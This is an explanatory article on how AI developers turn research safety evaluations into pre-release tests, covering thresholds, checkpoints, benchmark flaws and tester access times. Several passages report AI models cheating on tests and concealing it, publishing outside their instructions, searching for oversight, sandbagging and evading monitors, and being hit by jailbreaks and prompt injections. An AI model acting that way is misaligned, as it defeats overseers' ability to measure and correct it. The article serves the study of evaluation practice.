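# From Safety Research to Release: How AI Companies Hand Over Safety Evaluations Before a Model Launches

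## The teams, documents and stages in a model release

Before AI companies release a new model, they run safety evaluations, which are structured tests for abilities or behaviour that could lead to harm. One evaluation might test whether a model can guide a beginner through making a known pathogen, and another might test whether it deletes files without permission. Researchers usually design these tests. Other people approve the launch, build the protections around the model, sell access to it and watch how the public uses it. In the handover, the staff who study a model pass tests, findings and responsibility to the staff who approve, launch and run it.

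By March 2025, twelve developers had issued policies on how they test for severe risks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Nine set levels of dangerous ability that call for extra protection, and nine gave some timing for the tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called these levels "Capability Thresholds" and the protections "Required Safeguards", while Google DeepMind called the levels "Critical Capability Levels". OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has also described in several documents since 2023 which teams do each part of the work.

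### From training run to public launch

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Preparation for launch overlaps with the first two.

| Stage | Who can use the model | Who holds it | What they produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Staff who train and test it, inside closed computing environments | Researchers and evaluation staff | Test scores on saved versions of the model |
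| Internal deployment | The company's employees, for real work | The employees who use it and the staff who monitor them | Records of failures, and new tests |
| Preparation for launch | Employees and selected outside testers | Safeguard teams, an advisory group, executives | Reports, a recommendation, a decision |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | Product teams and the staff who watch live use | A public report, usage records, incident findings |

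Research staff save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it, and evaluation staff test some of them. Training may continue afterwards, so the public may receive the August version of a model whose scores came from a June checkpoint. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on testing for the most severe risks, staff select a checkpoint to test during development if their forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

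OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an evaluation as a fixed set of tasks with defined criteria for judging what the model does. Staff run the same set on successive generations of models. Some evaluations give an agent (a model that works through a task with tools such as a browser or a command line) a task obstructed by an explicit prohibition and record whether the agent circumvents the prohibition. Others measure ability in a dangerous field. For biological weapons, OpenAI had specialists write tests on five steps from the first idea for a weapon to its release, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work.

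Capability tests affect a launch through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a company's policy requires extra protection. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. The threshold above High is "Critical", and Astra, a 2026 model, is the first that OpenAI has placed there. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI judged that the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

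Such a threshold is a description in words, so somebody has to decide whether a set of scores meets it. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) listed as a useful practice setting thresholds specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. It also said that evaluation science was probably too young for tests to detect every risk reliably. OpenAI combines scores with what it calls holistic judgement, which includes, for example, assessing how sound the test's method was. The decision on Astra took some weeks. In August the company had only preliminary evidence that the model might be at Critical, and it ran more evaluations before the September finding.

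Safeguard teams start work when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. A safeguard is a measure that reduces harm from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests or restricting it to vetted users. OpenAI plans separately for malicious users and for misaligned models, which cause harm without anyone asking them to. Training a model to refuse may stop a criminal who asks for malware, but it does little to stop an agent from taking a destructive shortcut during a harmless job. Tight permissions and monitoring help more in that case.

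Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. If a model refuses nearly every request for help with an attack, but a patient user can still find a wording that works, the harm that user could do is part of the residual risk. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law, OpenAI deploys a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels only if it adds measures that bring the risk down. Staff also record why they accept the remaining risk and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate their reasoning. METR found no consensus on how much risk is acceptable, and no clear framework for deciding.

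A company's own staff often use a model for real work before its public release, which is called internal deployment. This can be riskier than the word "internal" suggests. OpenAI's employees can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack messages, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the November document. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods and, during limited internal use, began doing things that the existing evaluations had not caught. In one case it published results on a public code-sharing site, although its instructions were to post only on Slack. Staff paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures seen in internal use, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

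Before a public launch, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the evidence and advises the executives, who make the decision. A committee of the board oversees the executives.

External deployment makes the model available to people outside the company, for instance through ChatGPT. Product teams shape what customers can do with it, and their choices can require an old model to be tested again. OpenAI's 2025 framework treats a major new feature, or permission for customers to fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), as a new deployment if the existing reports no longer apply. At launch, OpenAI usually publishes a system card, which reports on the model's tests and safeguards. The cards for GPT-6.2, for example, cover tests of whether agents conceal obstacles from users or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. After launch, other staff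 monitor how the model is used, and response teams investigate and contain incidents.

### How the division of work developed

OpenAI spent roughly six months in 2022 and 2023 testing and adjusting GPT-4 before launching it in March 2023, and critics later compared shorter test periods with that figure. METR dates the first frontier safety policy to September 2023, so GPT-4's testers had no published capability thresholds to measure the model against.

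That autumn, in a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI said it was setting up a team called Preparedness to lead its work on catastrophic risk. The team would complement Safety Systems, an existing group that did research and built protections for models before and after deployment.

The first version of the Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, summarised its structure in four steps: the Preparedness team does the technical work, the SAG evaluates and recommends, leadership decides, and the board can overrule. OpenAI committed to evaluating its frontier models at every doubling of effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) and to launching only models that scored "medium" risk or lower with protections in place. The commentary welcomed most of this but warned that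 staff could easily optimise for ticking boxes, and that no small team can elicit everything from a model that internet users eventually will.

By February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* described a fuller division of labour. The Preparedness team identified, forecast and measured dangerous capabilities. Safety and alignment research teams worked to make models reliable and keep them aligned with human intent. Platform safety teams wrote the usage policies, monitored deployed models, acted against abusers and shared what they learned with the research teams.

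Two months later OpenAI replaced the 2023 framework with the 2025 version. It dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which had played no operational part, and adopted separate written reports on capabilities and safeguards, as Anthropic had done. It also said that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. That update was late or nearly late. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, when Astra might already have reached that level, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The 2025 text is therefore a better guide to how the parts fit together than to the exact rules in force at the end of 2026.

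In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI described applying safeguards earlier in training and across more internal testing. It had previously concentrated on preparing models for public release. This gives research staff some of the safeguard work that launch teams used to do.

### Why different people do the work

The most obvious reason to divide the work among teams is that it requires different skills. A biologist who can tell whether a model's laboratory advice would work isn't necessarily good at spotting abuse in live traffic, and the engineer who builds a filter may not know which biological questions matter.

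The jobs also run at different speeds. By 2025 OpenAI was releasing improved models more often, and it gave this as a reason for automated tests that could keep up. Expert testing and laboratory studies take more time and resources, so the company uses them periodically to check whether the automated tests still measure the right thing. Staff who monitor a running model work faster than either group, sometimes in minutes.

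Incentives can also conflict, because a product team succeeds when a model launches and an evaluator who finds a serious fault may delay the launch. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in its 2023 framework. As quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the company promised regular safety drills to test its process against "the pressures of our business and our own culture". Separate testers give the company a judgement from people with less to gain from release, but the person who knows a test's weak points may be absent when somebody else relies on its score. Putting testers inside product teams would ease that problem but bring back the conflict of interest.

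### What has to cross

The staff who study a model have to pass four things to the staff who release and run it: the test, its result, its caveats, and the responsibility for acting on the result. A company can pass on any one of these without the others.

The test includes the model version, settings and software it is run with, as well as the questions. To estimate what a determined attacker could get out of a model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at the most capable settings, with the best available scaffold (software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps). If a release team receives only the questions and runs them on the ordinary public version, a low score might mean that the model refused even though it was able to do the task. The recipients also need somebody to keep the test up to date, because OpenAI has found that a simulated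 environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognise as artificial.

At OpenAI, staff send evaluation results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in a Capabilities Report. The report has to identify the checkpoint and settings they tested, because otherwise the SAG cannot tell whether the results came from the model awaiting launch.

Caveats change what a reader can conclude from an evaluation score. OpenAI asks staff to include in the Capabilities Report any observation that should affect how people interpret the results, and to list notable limitations in the matching report on safeguards. One standing caveat is that a single round of testing gives a lower bound on a model's ability, since outsiders may later find better ways to elicit it. Another concerns models that recognise a test. In a study that OpenAI describes, models that reasoned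 extensively about what an evaluation was looking for respected warnings more often in live use than in comparable tests. The models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in live use. An executive who knows this could use the scores to compare two models, but should not read either score as the rate of misbehaviour to expect after launch, an easy mistake to make without the caveat.

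Responsibility for acting is the hardest of the four to put in a report, because it depends on who receives the report and what they must do next. Under the 2025 framework, a model at High stays unreleased by default until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but someone must still be responsible for deciding what is sufficient. OpenAI has since written a more exact rule for models in training and testing, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Automated monitors send likely violations of critical security boundaries to safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity, even without proof that the model was doing harm.

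## Turning a research evaluation into a routine release test

A researcher who has built a safety evaluation can watch each run, read the transcripts and restart a task that crashed. A release test has to produce a usable result when somebody else runs it, on a model she has never seen, shortly before a launch. To turn the evaluation into a release test, staff have to state the threat, choose tasks that stand in for it, build the grader and the test software, and decide how hard to push the model. They then set a score that calls for further action, check that score against evidence that takes longer to collect, name an owner for the test, and decide when to rebuild it. At each step, the researcher knows things that the test files may not contain.

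### Fast tests and slow tests

OpenAI splits its capability tests into scalable evaluations and deep dives. A scalable evaluation is an automated test that OpenAI can run before every release the Preparedness Framework covers. It measures a proxy, something easier to measure than the danger itself, and has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Deep dives take longer, and staff use their results to check the automated tests. A deep dive can be a laboratory study, an assessment by an outside organisation, red-teaming (in which specialists try to get harmful help out of the model), or anything else the Safety Advisory Group requests.

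The split lets testing keep pace with more frequent releases. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), some improvements no longer needed a major new training run.

Under OpenAI's framework, every covered model goes through the automated tests. If no score crosses its indicative threshold, the SAG may conclude that the model is below High and recommend nothing more. A wrongly low score can therefore end the inquiry, whereas a wrongly high one leads only to an unnecessary deep dive.

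OpenAI guards against this partly by treating the result of any single round of elicitation (testers' efforts to bring out the most a model can do) as a lower bound on the model's capability. For example, a model that solves 55 of 100 tasks in testing may solve 70 several months later for a user with better tools.

High scores also need careful interpretation. OpenAI notes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not establish that it has. A student who passes a virology exam may not be able to grow a virus, but one who fails it badly probably can't. The most reassuring result is therefore a low score on an easy test after testers have tried hard to raise the score.

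### Preset scores and argued cases

Anthropic does not rely on a single deciding score. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, says the company cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. The policy instead asks for analysis and argument that make a strong case for safety, and it concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

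Two Anthropic system cards from September 2026 show how this works. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports biology and chemistry tests run by people alongside automated ones. Three weeks later, in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged that the new model fell short of CB-2, the company's threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons. Across all the tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, and it had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1.

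Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on sabotage risk for Claude Opus 4.6 to avoid relying on those assessments alone. After reading the card for a November model, the commentator thezvi objected more bluntly in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then goes by feel, and that readers need to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Thezvi agreed with the company's verdict on biology.

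Setting a threshold score in advance protects against changing it after seeing the result. OpenAI gets less of this protection than its terminology suggests, because its thresholds are only indicative and its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can weigh them against other evidence. Even so, someone would still need to explain a score above the threshold.

Google DeepMind also combines automated tests with manual red-teaming by specialist teams, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, an overview from November 2026. Excerpts in METR's survey show that the company sets its Critical Capability Levels by identifying the main foreseeable paths to a severe harm, then defining each level as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one. This gives test writers a clear target, since a model that lacks any of those abilities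 can't complete the path. The first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is harder to turn into a score. A model reaches it if it helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to increase expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. No automated test measures that increase directly, so staff also have to infer from proxies whether a model has reached the level.

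### From a threat to a score

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can break into company networks by itself. OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity covers, among other things, automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, so she has to decide what counts as reasonably hardened. She chooses a fully patched network with ordinary monitoring, and an attacker who starts without a stolen password. The SAG approves OpenAI's threat models, so the general reasoning is recorded, but a smaller decision, such as leaving out stolen passwords, may not be. A release team that inherits the test without her could take a low score as reassurance about attacks that start with a stolen password, which the test didn't cover.

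She then builds a hundred simulated networks, each containing a file that the model must steal. Any such set of tasks leaves something out, and the person who chose them is the most likely to remember what. OpenAI uses biological tests as indicators for its whole category of biological and chemical weapons, because biological threats are potentially more severe, so a model with an unusual strength in chemistry might go undetected. Anthropic argued in a paper published on 13 November, according to Business Standard, that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A model might refuse a question at first and answer it after the user has reframed it several times.

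The grader is the program that decides whether the model succeeded, here by checking for the stolen file. Other software starts each network, gives the model its tools and enforces the time limit. Moving a test to new software can change its scores. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation, set up its own runs of SWE-Bench Pro, a test in which models add features to real software. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that CAIS found faults in the testing framework, contributed fixes, and documented its hardware because it might affect results. CAIS checked its setup by reproducing the scores that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. A release team can make the same check if the researcher leaves it one old model with a known score. Otherwise, the team can't easily tell whether a low score is due to a weak model or a broken installation.

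How hard testers should push a model depends on the attacker in the threat model. If OpenAI plans to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), its testers should also fine-tune the model, because anyone could do so after release. Testers can miss even basic techniques. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and found that some evaluations had not let the model try several times and keep the best answer, or had not prompted it to reason step by step. The company thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated the model's abilities, and it began tracking the gaps. A team is more likely to make the same mistake if it inherits only the task files, without the prompts and settings that the evaluation's author found by trial and error.

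The researcher now needs to set a score that would be cause for concern. She picks 60 out of 100, perhaps because a professional penetration tester solved about that many tasks. If she doesn't write the reason down, the release team can't tell whether a score of 58 should also concern them.

### Sixty tasks out of a hundred

Say the model's true success rate on these tasks is 65%, so it is over the line. If each task is an independent trial with that chance of success, the number of tasks it solves, X, follows a binomial distribution. To find the chance that one run falls short, add up the chances of every score from 0 to 59:

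P(X ≤ 59) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.65^k × 0.35^(100 − k), for k = 0 to 59, ≈ 0.12

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick which k tasks the model solves. A rough check using a normal curve gives the same answer. The expected score is 65 and the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.65 × 0.35), or about 4.8. The cut-off, halfway between 59 and 60, is about 1.15 standard deviations below the expected score. About 12% of the curve lies below that point, so the test would miss this model in roughly one run in eight.

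Now the release team moves the test to its own software, which cuts off slow commands after a minute. The model is as capable as before, but its success rate falls to 57%. With 0.57 and 0.43 in place of 0.65 and 0.35, the same sum gives a chance of about 69% that the test misses the model.

| How the team runs the test | Chance of missing the model, original software (65%) | Chance of missing the model, transferred software (57%) |
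|---|---|---|
| One run, threshold 60 | about 12% | about 69% |
| Average of five runs, threshold 60 | under 1% | about 90% |
| One run, threshold 55 | under 2% | about 31% |

Averaging repeated runs reduces random error. With the original software, averaging five runs almost eliminates the chance of a miss. With the transferred software, it makes a miss more likely, because the average falls closer to 57 and the other runs offset any run that would have raised the alarm by chance. A team that sees five consistent scores may also trust them more.

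Repeating the test also can't make up for a poor choice of tasks. Tasks differ in difficulty, and a model may solve some of them every time and others never. Its scores on the same hundred tasks will then vary less from run to run than the binomial calculation predicts, but they are weak evidence of how it would do on a different hundred.

Repeating the test helps the team find the software fault. Suppose the team runs an old model known to succeed 65% of the time. A single score of 57 or lower would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the team might dismiss it. An average that low over five runs would almost never occur by chance.

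Lowering the threshold to 55 reduces both kinds of miss but leads to more deep dives on models that turn out to be below the danger level. OpenAI has accepted this tradeoff in some cases. It says it has treated models as over a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. In August it took a similar approach to Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

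### Checking the score and keeping the test working

The researcher still has to check that a score of 65 on simulated networks reflects how much the model helps in attacks on real ones. She could give the model to a few professional penetration testers and watch them attack a realistic target. If they get no further than they would have without it, her tasks are too easy and the threshold of 60 is too low.

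Anthropic ran exercises of this type with expert teams for Claude Mythos 5.2, and thezvi quotes the results. In the group working on a problem about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. In the group working on rare earths, 14 of 16 said the same. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found the model poor at judging what was new and which technical details mattered. The participants' estimates are opinions, and some teams had trouble with the product. Even so, an automated knowledge test could easily have measured the model's skill with the literature and missed its poor judgement.

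Once the researcher returns to research, someone else has to own the test. The owner decides whether a strange score is valid, repairs broken tasks, and can withdraw the test altogether. Without an owner, the test keeps producing scores even after they are no longer meaningful. The owner also needs a budget, because checking a test can take a lot of work. When OpenAI audited two coding tests in 2026, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks on one, and five reviewed each of 286 tasks on the other, for a total of more than 2,200 individual reviews.

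The owner also needs to know when to rebuild the evaluation. OpenAI says that it watches for better elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed, which leaves the timing to judgement. A more definite plan would list the events that make a score suspect, such as a leak of the answers, a change of test software, a rise in cheating, or saturation, when models score so close to the top that the test no longer separates them.

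### Two coding tests that stopped working

OpenAI tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, so flaws in coding tests can affect its safety decisions. For much of 2024 and 2025, the standard test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source projects. The model gets a description of a bug and must change the code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an older version and removing the bad ones.

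OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not have, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the problem description never mentioned. One problem asked for a change to a diagram tool, and its tests loaded a function called "get_annotation". The description did not give that name, so a correct solution that named the function differently would fail.

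OpenAI chose those 138 problems because they were hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. It amounts to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500. The best models were then scoring 80.9%, so flawed problems could account for most of the 19% left unsolved.

Strict tests make a model look weaker than it is, but the audit also found a fault that raises scores. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one from OpenAI, one from Anthropic and one from Google, for up to 15 turns on each problem. All three could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them showed that it knew the project's release notes, which revealed a requirement missing from the description. Evaluators can't assume the two errors cancel, because the first depends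 on how the tests were written and the second on what a particular model saw in training.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 of the tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated these and found 200 broken, or 27.4% of the whole set. Human engineers found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, which may be low because neither group gave the other 445 tasks the same review.

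The best model passed 587 tasks, or 80.3%, but only 531 tasks in the whole test were sound by the agents' count, and 482 by the engineers'. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or 105 by the engineers' count. Some of these had tests so thin that an incomplete solution could pass. Others may have needed a lucky guess or a remembered answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

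OpenAI attributes much of the trouble to the tasks' origins. Volunteers on open-source projects wrote each task's hidden tests to check one specific change, often after long discussion. The benchmark's builders took over the tests without that discussion, much as a release team takes over a researcher's files.

### Three answers from one set of runs

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and tried to calculate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

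GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, the model hid code in intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

METR usually marks such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left.

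Each treatment can be defended. A model that steals the answer hasn't done the task, so counting the attempt as a failure seems fair. But the model has still found and exploited a weakness in a computer system, which might be exactly what a test of hacking ability is meant to detect. METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. If a company had set an indicative threshold of 24 hours, the model would have been under it by the usual rule and over it by the other two. A release team that received only the 11.3-hour figure would have had no reason to look further.

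METR still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI ability. METR also suspects that the prompts in the test software and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats. A team that rewrites the instructions while installing a test could change the result without noticing.

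### Saturation and models that recognise a test

A saturated test can also leave staff with a score they don't believe. For its September card on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested how well the model could run a covert influence campaign, using a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. The score fell within the range associated with the company's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the campaign's targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sound, but they were presumably also true of the test before the run. If a company accepts such reasons only after a high score, it will be reassured by low scores and discount high ones. A test owner could avoid this by replacing the test before the next model, or by agreeing beforehand that a high score leads to a study with real people.

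A test is harder to fix when the model can recognize it as a test. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. A model that detects a test might behave better than usual, or it might sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous ability. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, testers who find sandbagging can either use an elicitation method that overcomes it or make a conservative upper estimate of what the model would have scored, but neither option covers sandbagging they miss.

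Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging, but the model was among the most capable the company had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at finishing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which makes the monitoring result somewhat less reassuring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limitations of its analysis that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

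METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model cheating and trying to conceal it, which suggests that the monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. By the same reasoning, a later model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since it might have learned to evade the monitoring. METR thinks a traditional evaluation before release can't distinguish a well-behaved model from one that hides its faults, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell them apart.

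## Testing in parallel with training, and the time testers get

Safety testing starts while a model is still changing. If a company finished the model first and then gave testers as long as they wanted, their results would describe exactly what the public received. OpenAI (2025) ran automated tests on GPT-4.5 throughout its training and on early checkpoints, then ran a final set on the version it launched. Outside red teamers, who try to break models, also had snapshots of the o1 models at different stages of training and safety work, from early August to mid-September 2024. OpenAI launched o1-preview on 12 September.

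Starting tests during training has safety advantages. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development, so tests that began after training would come too late. If testers find a fault during training, researchers may still be able to train it away. Testing during training also gets a model to market sooner, which helps a company compete.

Testing also overlaps with product work, because tests of the model alone can't find faults elsewhere in the product, such as in how connectors to other services handle data. Before the launch of GPT-5, two outside groups spent two weeks attacking ChatGPT's connectors with prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that the model will read. They reported 47 findings, of which 10 were notable. OpenAI changed the connectors and their safeguards before release and left some other fixes for later.

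### Which version to test

Developers train a model in two broad stages: pre-training, in which it learns from a very large body of text, and post-training, in which they shape how it behaves, including what it refuses to do. Two checkpoints with the same pre-training may have much the same knowledge but behave quite differently.

Later training usually adds ability, so a high capability score on an early checkpoint is good evidence about the released model, while a low score is weaker evidence. OpenAI tested a near-final version of o1-preview, and its *o1 System Card* reports that the final model did slightly better on several tests.

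Results about behaviour are harder to apply to later versions of a model. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models scheme against their developers, gave the o1 models a goal that conflicted with the developers' own. An earlier version searched its files for signs of oversight before acting on that goal. The launched version had received more safety training, so testers could not tell from this result whether it would do the same.

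OpenAI sometimes relies on tests of an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* describes red teaming and two studies of persuasion with human participants, all on a near-final checkpoint. The launched model had the same base and small improvements from post-training, and OpenAI judged that the earlier findings still held. That is plausible if the change was small, but outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that it was. With o1, OpenAI also re-ran jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals) that people had written against earlier versions. This shows whether the old attacks still work on the new model, but it can't find new ones.

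Testing the final checkpoint means testing a model with the same training as the released one, but customers use a product that also has filters, tools, settings and standing instructions from the developer. For example, OpenAI ran its GPT-5 capability tests at a higher verbosity than customers could select, and it warned that verbosity can affect scores. The safeguards may also change after the model is final. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak for cyber requests in the version of GPT-5.5 it received. OpenAI then updated the safeguards and reported that the launch configuration blocked the serious attacks that outside testers had verified. According to the blogger eido-askayo (2026), UK AISI could not verify that final configuration, so the evidence that the update worked comes from OpenAI.

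Some outside testers also get a variant that doesn't refuse requests. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one with the usual refusals removed. A high score on such a variant shows what someone could do after getting past the safeguards, but not how hard it would be to get past them. The variant is also a slightly different model from the one released. OpenAI's research-only versions of o1 went through different post-training from the launched models, which might have affected their abilities as well as their tendency to refuse.

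SecureBio, an organisation that tests models' biological abilities, tested two GPT-5.5 checkpoints with OpenAI's filter for biological content switched off, but the model itself still refused many requests. It wholly or partly refused 23% of samples in one task on DNA screening, and it refused so many protein-design tasks that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the rest. These refusals hid some of the model's ability, and because the filter was off, SecureBio also couldn't say how well the released product would refuse.

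Testing only what has changed since the last model takes the least work. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for biological research, from GPT-5.5. Outside biology, OpenAI considered the two comparable and published no new results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a similar approach to GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model using more parallel computation. OpenAI generally treats the ordinary model's results as "strong proxies" for Pro's, and tests Pro separately where the extra computation could affect the risk.

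Testers who check only what changed between versions can draw conclusions about the released model only if the earlier result was sound and the change had no effects outside the area they tested. Small differences can also add up. Suppose a model scores 50 on a test with a threshold of 60, and the company treats a gain of less than 5 points as too small to investigate. Four updates that each add 3 points would bring the score to 62 without triggering an investigation. The company would catch this if it compared each update with the last full assessment as well as with the previous update.

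### Which updates need fresh tests

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing safeguards report addresses that threshold's risks. This includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and any agent that substantially extends what AI can do, even if only employees will use it.

The rule covers smaller updates and distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model at lower cost, only if they bring an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability. Identifying such an increase requires measuring it, so somebody has to run at least a quick test to decide whether the full tests are necessary. The SAG settles ambiguous cases.

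A footnote adds an exemption for models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from one it has found to be below High. (Quantizing stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory.) These models ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless staff have reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. The exemption made good sense in April 2025, when OpenAI believed that none of its models had reached High. Four months later it treated GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry, so a small model distilled from GPT-5 would fall outside the exemption. The small model might well be less dangerous than GPT-5, but the footnote gives no grounds for assuming so.

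The framework also allows OpenAI to reuse safeguards, and the company expects that most deployments will need few new ones. Reusing them saves time without much loss if the new model resembles the old one. But if the new model is better at getting around a monitor, old tests of that monitor may no longer apply.

### How long outside testers get

An outside tester's access period runs from when the tester can first use a model until the company withdraws access, but people may spend much less time than that working on the model. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026, and three of its experts spent a total of about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the model. SecureBio also ran automated tests. For Claude Opus 4.5, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had access for one week, which included at least two or three days of red teaming.

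*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists such periods. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, miclchen made spot checks and corrections, and the list carries a warning to check the original sources. It quotes system cards and evaluators' reports, but the rows below that depend on it alone are less certain than those taken directly from a card or report. The weekday counts include public holidays.

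| Model and launch | Tester and version | Published period | Weekdays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR, o1-preview | 3 to 9 September, with an earlier version from 26 August | 5 | OpenAI |
| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | METR, earlier checkpoint | 7 days | 5 | OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | METR, earlier checkpoints | 15 days, or "three weeks" in METR's report | 10 to 15 | OpenAI (2025), miclchen |
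| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR, first checkpoint on 10 July | 10 July to preliminary results on 1 August | 17 | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI, early snapshot | From 22 September, for less than a week | 5 at most | miclchen |
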